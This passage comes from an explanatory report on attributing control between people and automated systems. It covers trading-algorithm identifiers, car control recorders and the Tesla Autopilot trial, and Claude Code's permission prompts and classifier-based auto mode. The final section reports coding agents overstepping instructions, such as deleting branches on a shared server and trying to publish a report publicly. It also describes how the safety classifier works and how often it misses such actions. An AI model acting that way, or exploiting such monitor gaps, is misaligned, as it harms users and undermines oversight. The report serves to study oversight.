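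The record lists a person by a national identifier of up to 35 characters and an algorithm by an identifier of up to 50. The firm creates the algorithm's identifier, subject to three conditions in the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*. Each set of code or trading strategy must have its own identifier, whatever products or markets it trades in. The firm must use that identifier consistently and never reassign it to another algorithm. Knight's flag was a switch inside a program, but it shows the danger of using one label to mean different things at different times.

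Sometimes several people or algorithms contribute to a decision, but each field has room for only one. If several people made an investment decision, the firm names the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it fixed in advance. It must likewise choose the trader or algorithm primarily responsible for execution.

The fields are meant to catch market abuse. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) explains that whoever chooses the venue or conditions of an order may be manipulating the market, so regulators want to know which person or algorithm made that choice. Stable codes let regulators find everything one algorithm did across many stocks and exchanges. The European Commission's *RTS on record keeping* (2025) extends the idea to crypto-assets by requiring crypto firms to record the person or algorithm behind an investment decision.

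### An order that a person decides and an algorithm executes

In an invented example, a trader at an investment firm decides to buy 60,000 shares in a manufacturer with the firm's own money. The trader passes the job to an execution algorithm, which splits it into 120 orders of 500 shares and picks the moment and the exchange for each. The exchange's record of one of these orders would include the following:

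| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Firm that submitted the order | The firm's 20-character legal entity identifier |
| 3. Client | Blank, because the firm has no client here |
| 4. Investment decision | The trader's national identifier |
| 5. Execution | EXECSPLIT0042 |
| 7. Trading capacity | DEAL (dealing on own account) |
| 9. Date and time | 2026-10-14T12:20:05.1234567Z |
| 15. Sequence number | 88213 |

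If the algorithm sends all 120 orders within a second and pushes the price up, the record shows that the trader chose the share and the algorithm chose the timing. If an algorithm had also picked the share, field 4 would contain a code for that algorithm instead of identifying a person. If an outside client had asked for these shares, the client's identifier would go in field 3 and field 4 would stay blank, because nobody inside the firm made the investment decision. If the client had left the choice to the firm, field 4 would identify the person or algorithm that made it.

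The rules on algorithms can still apply when a trader is involved. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, has clarified that trading counts as algorithmic if a computer sets even one parameter of the order. This excludes systems that only route orders or do work after the trade.

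The fields are less informative when the trader overrides the algorithm. The trader might get nervous halfway through and choose the exchange for an order by hand while the algorithm still controls its timing. The firm then has to decide which of them was primarily responsible and record only that one in field 5. An investigator would need the firm's internal logs to find out that they had shared control.

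Knight's orders would have been even harder to code. They came from customers of other brokers, so for the genuine child orders, field 4 would have been blank and field 5 would have held the router's code. Because Knight believed that all eight servers were running the new software, it would probably have reported the same code for all of them, and the record would have attributed Power Peg's trades to the function that was working correctly. A decision-maker field is reliable only if the firm knows what software it is running. No person at Knight had decided to buy the surplus shares, which ended up as the firm's own.

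### Clocks that agree to a fraction of a millisecond

An investigator who wants to know whether one order caused another has to know which came first. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) therefore requires trading venues and the firms that use them to synchronise their clocks with Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). It sets the tolerances in its *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025):

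| Activity | Largest permitted error | Smallest unit recorded |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency algorithmic trading by a firm | 100 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds or finer |
| Trading venue that responds within 1 millisecond | 100 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds or finer |
| Slower trading venue | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond or finer |
| Trading by voice | 1 second | 1 second or finer |

A microsecond is a millionth of a second. The timestamps of the fastest systems are a thousand times finer than their permitted error, so the last few digits can suggest more certainty than there is. If each of two clocks may be wrong by up to δ, they can disagree with each other by up to 2δ. An investigator can be sure that the event with the earlier timestamp really came first only if

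|t₁ − t₂| > 2δ

For two fast exchanges, 2δ is 200 microseconds, so if their timestamps for two events are 150 microseconds apart, the order of the events is still uncertain. The problem is smaller within a single exchange, because the exchange must also give each event a sequence number.

Firms and venues must document where their systems add the timestamp, show that this point stays the same and check their compliance at least once a year. Otherwise one firm might stamp an order when its algorithm creates it and another when the order leaves its systems. The EU published these clock rules in November 2025 as Regulation 2025/1155, according to A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ* (2025). They have applied since 2 March 2026, when they replaced rules from 2017.

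Knight's staff had an hour and a half between the first email and the opening of the market, so precise clocks would not have prevented the loss.

### Testing, kill functions and named staff

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) contains the main European rules for firms that run trading algorithms. It covers every kind of execution or order management system, so a firm could not leave out a router like SMARS by arguing that the router only carried out other people's decisions.

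Before an algorithm goes live, the firm must test it in an environment separate from the real market and check that its systems communicate properly with the exchange's. A person designated by senior management must authorise the launch and each substantial update. The firm must also set limits in advance, for example on the number and value of orders.

Once the algorithm is running, the firm must monitor it in real time, with alerts that go off within five seconds of a problem. The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's outstanding orders on every exchange it uses. For this, it must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Another control counts how often a strategy has repeated itself and, at a preset number, switches the system off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

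The repetition limit looks like the best protection against a failure like Knight's, because it does not depend on anybody understanding what is going wrong. A kill function only cancels waiting orders. It cannot undo completed trades, and Knight was completing about 1,500 a second. Somebody also has to decide to use it. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and people in that position may well keep looking for the bug instead of shutting the system down.

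National regulators have applied these rules differently in areas such as testing, governance, outsourcing and pre-trade controls, which check orders before they go out. On 26 February 2026, ESMA published guidance for them on these areas, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which also touches on the growing use of artificial intelligence in trading. The briefing followed a joint review of pre-trade controls in 2024. It clarifies how regulators should supervise the existing requirements and adds no new ones. It is not binding, but a summary by the law firm CMS, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

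### From the code to a person

If an algorithm both chose a share and executed the order, fields 4 and 5 each contain an algorithm's code rather than a person's. Critics can fairly object that this identifies nobody who could explain the trade, pay for the damage or lose a job over it. The rules' wording could also mislead, because it describes the algorithm as "responsible" for the decision. That makes sense if it only means that the algorithm made the choice, but not if it means that no person has to answer for the result.

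Supporters of the fields can reply that the code always appears with Field 1, which identifies the firm, and that the firm is answerable to the regulator whichever algorithm it used. The regulator can ask the firm what EXECSPLIT0042 is, which desk runs it, who authorised its launch and who approved the last update. The firm cannot easily claim not to know, because the rules on algorithms require it to have that information. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2017) also requires a firm's own records to identify the trader responsible for an investment decision.

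This reply seems right about liability and accountability. Knight's case shows that a regulator can penalise a firm without identifying a culprit, and a code that leads to a register and a signature makes it easier to find the managers who should explain what happened. The codes might also help during an accident. If all the positions in the 33 Account had carried the code of the system that created them, Knight's staff could have traced them to SMARS much sooner.

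The reply is weaker on individual responsibility. The person who authorised an algorithm may have understood it no better than Knight's chief executive understood SMARS. Firms also set their own criteria for primary responsibility. A firm that named the algorithm whenever one helped to execute an order would rarely name a person in field 5.

The fields also do not cover omissions. Knight's worst failures were a check that nobody made and emails that nobody read, and neither was an investment decision or an execution. An exchange's order record does not show who was supposed to be watching the algorithm at 9:30 that morning, or who had the authority to switch it off.

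## Cars that drive part of the time: the required recorder and the Benavides v. Tesla trial

In a car that drives itself for part of a journey, it can be just as hard to establish who was in control and who should have been watching, because the person behind the wheel may be driving, supervising or just a passenger at different times. After a crash, that person may misremember the last few seconds or have a reason to misreport them. One United Nations regulation therefore requires a recorder that shows whether the person or the system was driving.

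### The recorder in UN Regulation No. 157

Regulation No. 157, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the conditions for approving cars with an automated lane keeping system. Once the driver switches it on, the system steers, accelerates and brakes without supervision. The driver can override it at any time. If a situation arises that the system can't handle, it signals the driver to take over, and the car's own screens must immediately stop showing any film or email. If the driver does not respond, the system must stop the car.

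Every such car must carry a data storage system for automated driving, which makes an entry whenever one of these events occurs:

| Event | Reasons the recorder distinguishes |
|---|---|
| Activation | None |
| Deactivation | Driver used the off switch, steered, or pressed a pedal while holding the wheel |
| Request to take over | Planned event, unplanned event, driver unresponsive, driver absent or unbuckled, system failure, driver pressed a pedal |
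| Driver's input reduced or blocked | None |
| Emergency manoeuvre | Start and end, as separate entries |
| Automatic stop after an unanswered request | None |
| Collision | Detected collision, or a trigger for the separate crash recorder |
| Severe failure | Lane keeping system or another part of the car |

With each entry, the recorder saves the type of event, the reason for it, the date, the time to the nearest second and the version of the lane keeping software. The time may be wrong by up to one second. The recorder does not have to save speed, location or camera images. A separate crash recorder, the event data recorder, saves speed and braking just before a crash.

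Under the regulation, national law determines how long the data must remain available. A footnote recommends space for 2,500 timestamps, which should cover six months of use, or about 14 entries a day. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest entries first. The data must survive a severe crash and a loss of power, and investigators must be able to read it through a standard interface. Manufacturers must also protect the data against tampering.

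The list is short partly because it was not designed for lawsuits. In 2022 GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, agreed that the recorder's main purposes were to monitor safety and to identify when the automated system was in control. It accepted that people might also use the data to settle liability.

In Germany, Section 63a of the Road Traffic Act requires a car to save its position as well as the time whenever control passes between driver and system or the system asks the driver to take over, as the motoring club ADAC explains in *Fahrmodusspeicher für automatisierte Fahrfunktionen* (2019). The data must normally be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. ADAC complained at the time that nobody had settled where to store the data or how people entitled to see it would get access.

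### Nine seconds on a motorway

In an invented example, an automated system is driving a car at 108 km/h on a German motorway while the driver reads emails on a phone. The car reaches roadworks where workers have removed the lane markings.

| Time | What happens | What the recorder saves |
|---|---|---|
| 08:02:10 | The driver switches the system on | Activation |
| 08:41:00 | The system asks the driver to take over | Request to take over, unplanned event |
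| 08:41:04 | The warning gets stronger and the seat vibrates | Nothing |
| 08:41:07 | The driver looks up from the phone | Nothing |
| 08:41:09 | The driver grips the wheel and brakes | Deactivation, braking while holding the wheel |
| 08:41:11 | The car hits a maintenance lorry | Collision |

This record would prove that the system was driving until 08:41:09 and had already issued a takeover request. The driver could not credibly deny the request, and the manufacturer could not claim that the driver had been in control all morning. The two positions saved under German law would be about 270 metres apart, and investigators could go there to inspect the road where the markings were missing. Because each timestamp may be a second out, the driver could have taken from seven to eleven seconds to respond.

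The record would also show that the driver was in control when the car hit the lorry. That is true but could easily mislead, because the driver had only two seconds, and a car travelling at 108 km/h needs nearly four to stop even with hard braking. A court that looked only at the last entry would make the driver what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over.

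A court that looked further back would have to ask whether the driver should have reacted sooner. German law requires drivers to take over without delay when the system asks, or when obvious circumstances show that they must. According to a paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament, "without delay" means without culpable hesitation, which has to be judged case by case. Nine seconds might be culpable if the lorry's flashing lights were visible from a kilometre away, but more forgivable if the lorry stood behind a bend and the system should have detected the roadworks earlier. The recorder does not save data on how visible the lorry was or when the system could have detected the roadworks.

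### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on. Regulation No. 157 did not exist yet, and Autopilot was less independent than the systems the regulation would cover. It combined cruise control, which manages speed and distance, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Engineers class this as Level 2 automation, in which the system helps continuously with speed and steering but the driver is fully responsible for driving.

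The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts both sides agreed on. Autopilot limited its speed to 45 mph on Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. About 66 seconds before the crash, the screen displayed a warning that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. He then dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it.

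The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign. The car's sensors and software detected the sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car did not sound an alarm or apply its emergency brakes. Autopilot shut down 1.65 seconds before the crash and displayed an alert that gave no cause. The car went straight across the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

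McGee told the emergency operator, "I was looking down". He told the police that he had been using cruise control and had run the stop sign.

It is hard to say who was driving, because McGee was pressing the accelerator, though never by more than 20% of its travel, while the software was steering. The two sides disagreed about whether the pedal had disabled Autopilot's speed control and the emergency brakes. Under Regulation No. 157, pressing the accelerator beyond a small threshold triggers a prompt for the driver to take over, so this kind of shared control should be brief. Autopilot, however, was designed to keep steering, and by Tesla's own account McGee was overriding its speed control for at least the last 20 seconds.

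### The data that Tesla said it did not have

A Tesla that crashes sends the company some of its operating data, including whether Autopilot was on, as the engineer Philip Koopman explained in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025). McGee's car sent Tesla a package called a collision snapshot within about three minutes of the crash. Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. The snapshot was probably the most valuable evidence of the crash, because Tesla can turn one into an annotated video of what the car's software detected.

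The police were the first to try to get the crash data. Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol testified that a Tesla lawyer told him he did not need a subpoena and then told him what to write in his request. According to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), a hostile account based on the trial transcripts, Tesla answered with call logs and a copy of the owner's manual but no snapshot.

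In June 2019 Riso took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which contained the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after it found evidence that he had, Thadani and Siddiqui reported in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*. Switching the computer on could have started an automatic update and overwritten the deleted files.

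Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla and began asking for the snapshot in May 2023. Tesla told them it had searched its servers and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the two computers from the Highway Patrol. They hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years copying data from wrecked Teslas. He found the data within minutes in a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it on the night of the crash. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' forensic engineer, presented the evidence at the trial. He had also found the snapshot's hash, which anyone could use to check whether a file from Tesla's servers was the one the car had sent.

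Tesla's explanation appears in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). Tesla's system normally indexes a snapshot under the identification number of the car's Autopilot computer and then under a number for the trip. The company said it had searched for both, found nothing, and so sincerely believed it had no snapshot. It called this a reasonable mistake, or negligence at worst. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. In his opening statement, Smith told the jury that Tesla would never have thought of hiding the data, because it showed McGee would have had time to react if he had been paying attention.

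The plaintiffs believed someone at Tesla had tried to delete the snapshot from the company's servers. An engineer who managed part of the Autopilot team testified that somebody had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to punish Tesla by deciding the case in their favour or by treating it as settled that Autopilot was defective.

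Bloom refused because she did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered Tesla to repay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering it themselves. A badly indexed file is a believable excuse on its own, but less so alongside the withdrawn testimony and the letter to the police, though Bloom had heard both sides and was better placed to judge. Either way, the plaintiffs went without the evidence for more than five years.

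### What the recovered data could settle

The snapshot showed that Autopilot was on, Autosteer was steering and McGee had not braked or turned the wheel. Moore also found that the car's map data marked the area as a "restricted Autosteer zone", and took this to mean that Autopilot had information that it should not have been operating there. Tesla described Card Sound Road as a route it had flagged for reduced speed, which would explain the 45 mph limit.

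Other disagreements remained after the data was recovered. The plaintiffs' lawyer told the jury that the snapshot showed McGee's hands off the wheel. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) wrote that the car had detected his hands on the wheel continuously for the last 20 seconds. Tesla also counted one audible and four visual warnings in the final 75 seconds. The court's order mentions only two messages, one about braking 66 seconds before the crash and another 1.65 seconds before it. The two accounts of the warnings are compatible only if most of the warnings came more than a minute before the crash.

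The distances in the evidence give a rough idea of who could have done what. At 62 mph, a car covers about 91 feet each second:

| Distance from the crash | What it refers to | Time left at 62 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | Junction visible to an attentive driver | 11 seconds |
| 350 feet | Radar detected the Tahoe, according to the plaintiffs | 3.8 seconds |
| 170 feet | Vehicle detected in the annotated video | 1.9 seconds |
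| 116 feet | Pedestrian detected in the annotated video | 1.3 seconds |

The braking distance is d = v² / 2a, where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. With hard braking on a dry road, at about 8 metres per second squared, it comes to roughly 160 feet. McGee would therefore have had plenty of time to stop if he had been looking ahead. An alarm at 170 feet would have come too late, because a driver typically needs over a second to react and the car would have covered most of the distance in that time. Automatic braking at 170 feet might just have stopped the car in time, and an alarm at 350 feet might have saved them.

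Tesla responded to the last two possibilities by saying that the car had detected the Tahoe in "shadow mode", which collects data for developing future features and cannot brake or steer. The emergency brakes, it said, used different rules and reacted only to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane. If that is right, the annotated video shows what some of the car's software had detected, but not what the software in control could act on. A control record needs to distinguish the two, much as the PROV format distinguishes information that shaped a result from information that was merely available. Moore had never said conclusively that the emergency brakes should have come on.

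### Driver override against design and marketing

Tesla mainly argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. He was speeding in the dark, knew the junction from dozens of earlier trips and had his foot on the accelerator while he felt around for a phone. McGee agreed that it had been his job to watch the road and react to stop signs. The plaintiffs did not dispute that, in the last five seconds, he was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash, and they accepted that his phone might have distracted him in any car.

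The plaintiffs asked the jury to consider three choices Tesla had made earlier, when it designed Autopilot. Tesla let drivers use the system on roads it was not intended for, checked their attention only through their hands on the wheel, and did not make the car brake for a vehicle parked beyond the end of the road.

The plaintiffs had a strong point about where Autopilot could operate. The owner's manual said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on Card Sound Road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had already recommended limiting such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

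Tesla replied that more than 70 car models offered driver assistance in 2019 and that only one, a Cadillac, used maps to restrict it to certain roads. The Cadillac's system let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which Tesla's did not. Under Florida law, juries must judge a design by the state of the art when the car was made. Even so, it is odd for a company to warn people not to use a product in a certain place when it could have disabled the product there. The plaintiffs' difficulty was proving causation, because their own experts conceded that switching Autopilot off on that road would not have stopped McGee from pressing the accelerator.

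The car's earlier records provide better evidence that Tesla should have done something about this driver. In three months of ownership, McGee had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locked him out for inattention. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot. On his last trip, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla had this data but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. McGee said he understood his responsibility, but he also believed that the car would stop for a parked vehicle, so he did not meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. Tesla could have inferred from the strikeouts that he was relying on Autopilot too much.

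Tesla objected that a few reckless drivers will misuse any safety feature and that McGee's hands were on the wheel when he crashed. Only four cars in 2019 had cameras that watched the driver's face, and Tesla said it was speculation that such a camera would have made McGee look up. Tesla also warned that cars that brake for objects outside their lane will sometimes brake for nothing and cause other crashes, and said no plaintiff's expert had contradicted this.

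The argument about marketing was weaker. Before McGee bought the car, Tesla had released a video stating that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". According to the court's order, parts of the video were staged and one car crashed during filming. But nobody could show that McGee had seen it, and he did not think statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had influenced his purchase. He thought he had probably watched other videos, including one in which drivers took their hands off the wheel. The marketing could still matter under Florida law, where the test is what an ordinary consumer would expect of a product. Tesla complained that the jury had heard Musk's predictions about future cars as if they described the 2019 model.

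In June 2025 Judge Bloom dismissed the claims that Tesla had manufactured the car badly and misrepresented it, but let the claims about its design and warnings go to trial. Fortune (2025) noted that few lawsuits over Tesla crashes reach trial, because courts often dismiss them or Tesla settles. The victims in this case were bystanders, who had not agreed to any owner's manual and had no chance to take control of the car. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, by contrast, the jury cleared Tesla after hearing that the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

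### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, after deliberating for less than a day. It put the compensation due at about $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled separately. Tesla therefore owed

0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

The compensatory damages reflect Tesla's 33% share of the fault, while the punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of the total. The jury could not have taken that 33% from the car's data, because it had to weigh McGee's few seconds of inattention against design decisions Tesla had made years earlier.

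The argument over the missing snapshot may also have influenced the jury. Bloom ruled that Tesla's handling of the data could not justify punitive damages, but she allowed the plaintiffs to argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects. Tesla called allowing that argument the most serious error of the trial. It quoted one of the plaintiffs' own experts, Mary Cummings, who had told a reporter that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. Those damages were the larger part of the award against Tesla. Cummings was not on the jury, so her explanation is an informed guess.

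Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. She refused in a decision made public in February 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), she wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit court (No. 26-10858), and the appeal was still pending in July 2026. That month, four business groups supported Tesla in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), arguing that a company that adds one safety feature should not become liable for leaving out others, because manufacturers would respond by adding none. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit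 the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026). If the court applied that limit to Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

The business groups' argument deserves some weight, since a rule that punished only companies with driver assistance would reward those that offer none. But the plaintiffs did not ask for a car that could never crash. Two of their three proposals, limiting where the system works and watching the driver more closely, concern how Tesla hands over control and to whom. It is fair to ask a manufacturer that delegates part of the driving to software to consider both.

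### The house in Katy, Texas

Another Tesla failed to turn at a T-junction on 19 June 2026, this time in Katy, Texas. The car, a 2025 Model 3, crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman in her front room. The driver told police that the self-driving software had been on.

NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report published on 15 July, confirms that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more advanced system. But data from the car indicated that the driver then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was traveling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

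| | Key Largo, 2019 | Katy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System engaged | Autopilot | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
| Accelerator | Pressed by no more than 20% | Pressed by 100% |
| Speed at or near the crash | About 62 mph | Over 70 mph |
| What the driver reported | Looking down for a phone | Using the self-driving software |
| Finding on fault | Driver 67%, Tesla 33% | None yet |

The software was on and the driver was overriding it, so the driver's statement and the data are consistent. An Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026) said the finding suggested the software was not to blame. That seems likely for the speed, because a driver who presses the pedal to the floor has taken control of it. But the NTSB's report gives no probable cause and states that all aspects of the crash remain under investigation.

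A pedal reading of 100% also doesn't show why the pedal was pressed. Someone may floor the accelerator deliberately, mistake it for the brake or lose consciousness with a foot on it. We would judge the driver very differently in each case. The reason could also matter for Tesla, since a designer might reasonably expect some drivers to hit the wrong pedal when a car surprises them. The report does not suggest that this happened in Katy, and investigators would need other evidence, such as medical records or footage from inside the car, to find out.

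### Who holds the record

Three days after the crash in Katy, Tesla's head of artificial intelligence, Ashok Elluswamy, posted on X that the driver had pressed the accelerator to 100%, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The NTSB gave the same figure three weeks later. Until then, the public had only Tesla's word, and Tesla stood to benefit from the claim. In Key Largo, where the missing data was partly unfavourable to Tesla, police and the victims' families got nothing comparable.

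This problem was known before either crash. When a Tesla hit a highway barrier in California in 2018, its data was in a proprietary format that only Tesla could read, according to Fortune (2018). A former managing director of the NTSB said this made a difficult investigation harder. The plaintiffs in Benavides needed a copy of the snapshot outside Tesla's control, or a right to read the one in the car. Hash chaining would not have helped them much, because nobody needed to alter the snapshot to keep it from them.

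Regulation No. 157 partly achieves this through its standard interface, but the Benavides jury would have learned little more from its recorder than a list of events and times. UN negotiators have been preparing a broader regulation for automated driving systems. UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* recommends that recorders also save the car's movements and sensor information around a collision. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would make the data, wherever the manufacturer stores it, retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard. The document would also let drivers see on the car's display when they had switched the system on and off.

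Both documents concern systems that do the driving themselves. Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are not in that category because they leave the driver responsible, even though shared control makes their crashes especially hard to analyze. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to its crash data and he could no longer recover it from a car like McGee's.

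## Coding agents: who reviews the routine actions in Claude Code

Coding agents, in which a language model writes and tests software for a programmer, can stop and wait for approval, whereas a car at 60 mph cannot wait for its driver to approve every movement of the wheel. These agents have therefore relied on permission prompts, which are requests for the user's approval before the agent acts. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a widely used coding agent. During 2026 Anthropic handed most of this approval work to a second language model after finding that users approved almost everything.

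### From request to action

A coding agent works in a loop. The programmer types a request, and the model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a command. Claude Code carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next one. The loop continues until the model finishes or asks a question, or the programmer interrupts it. Half of these runs end within about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic's usage study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). In early January, one run in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

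Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* explains that in manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission before most actions that would edit a file, run a command or use the network. This is the fifth of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. Manual mode should also produce an excellent control record, because a person has consented to every risky step.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's March engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people had stopped reading. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks. People evidently read plans, though they may reject one because they want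 a different design, not because they spotted a danger.

Many users had also found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in effect allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all checks. The first time someone uses that mode, Claude Code asks them to accept responsibility for what happens without permission checks, then saves the answer and doesn't ask again.

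The February study found that people delegate more as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (runs of the loop), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic concluded that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

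That is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect measure of supervision. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more steering. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* treated the rise as small, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The June figures describe settings across all users, so they don't show whether the pattern by experience has continued.

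### What the automated check examines

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most prompts. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. By early December it was the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, provided the software was up to date. Anthropic also announced in October that it would extend auto mode to most of its other Claude apps.

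In auto mode, a second language model, called the classifier, decides whether an action can go ahead. Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test and "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project, some on the programmer's computer and some on a server shared with colleagues.

| Proposed action | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read the test file | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
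| Edit code in the project folder | Programmer decides | Goes ahead |
| Run the tests | Programmer decides | Classifier decides |
| Delete old branches from the shared server | Programmer decides | Classifier decides, and should block it |

The last row resembles a real incident at Anthropic, in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a server. The request was vague, the user may have meant only the local copies, and the deletion was hard to reverse.

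Most edits inside the project folder skip the classifier because programmers can review and undo them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of every file. Auto mode therefore removes the need for anyone to approve these edits beforehand.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's proposed actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent's arguments could not lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the results because they can contain hostile instructions. Without the results, however, the classifier can lack facts it needs to judge an action. For example, it cannot tell that a command to cancel job 4812 would cancel a colleague's job if only an earlier result named the owner.

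The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons at more length about anything the first has flagged. In tests published in March, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, while both stages together blocked only 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, adding the second stage raised the share that passed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

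By default, the check blocks actions such as running code straight from the internet, sending sensitive data to outsiders, mass-deleting cloud storage and changing live systems. In one case at Anthropic, the check stopped the agent from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after the report failed to upload to an internal drive.

Users can add limits by typing them in the conversation. If a programmer writes "don't push" (don't send changes to the server), the classifier should block any attempt to do so until the programmer lifts the restriction. However, the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code may drop that message when it condenses a long session. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

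After a block, the agent usually tries another approach or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns control to the user through permission prompts, and auto mode resumes once the user approves one. When a program runs Claude Code with no user to ask, the agent continues without taking the blocked action. If the classifier wrongly allows an action, Claude Code does not prompt the user unless the user has written a rule that requires it.

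### The study with 1,053 testers

To compare the check with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the text had changed.

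The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the totals and the number of disagreements, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

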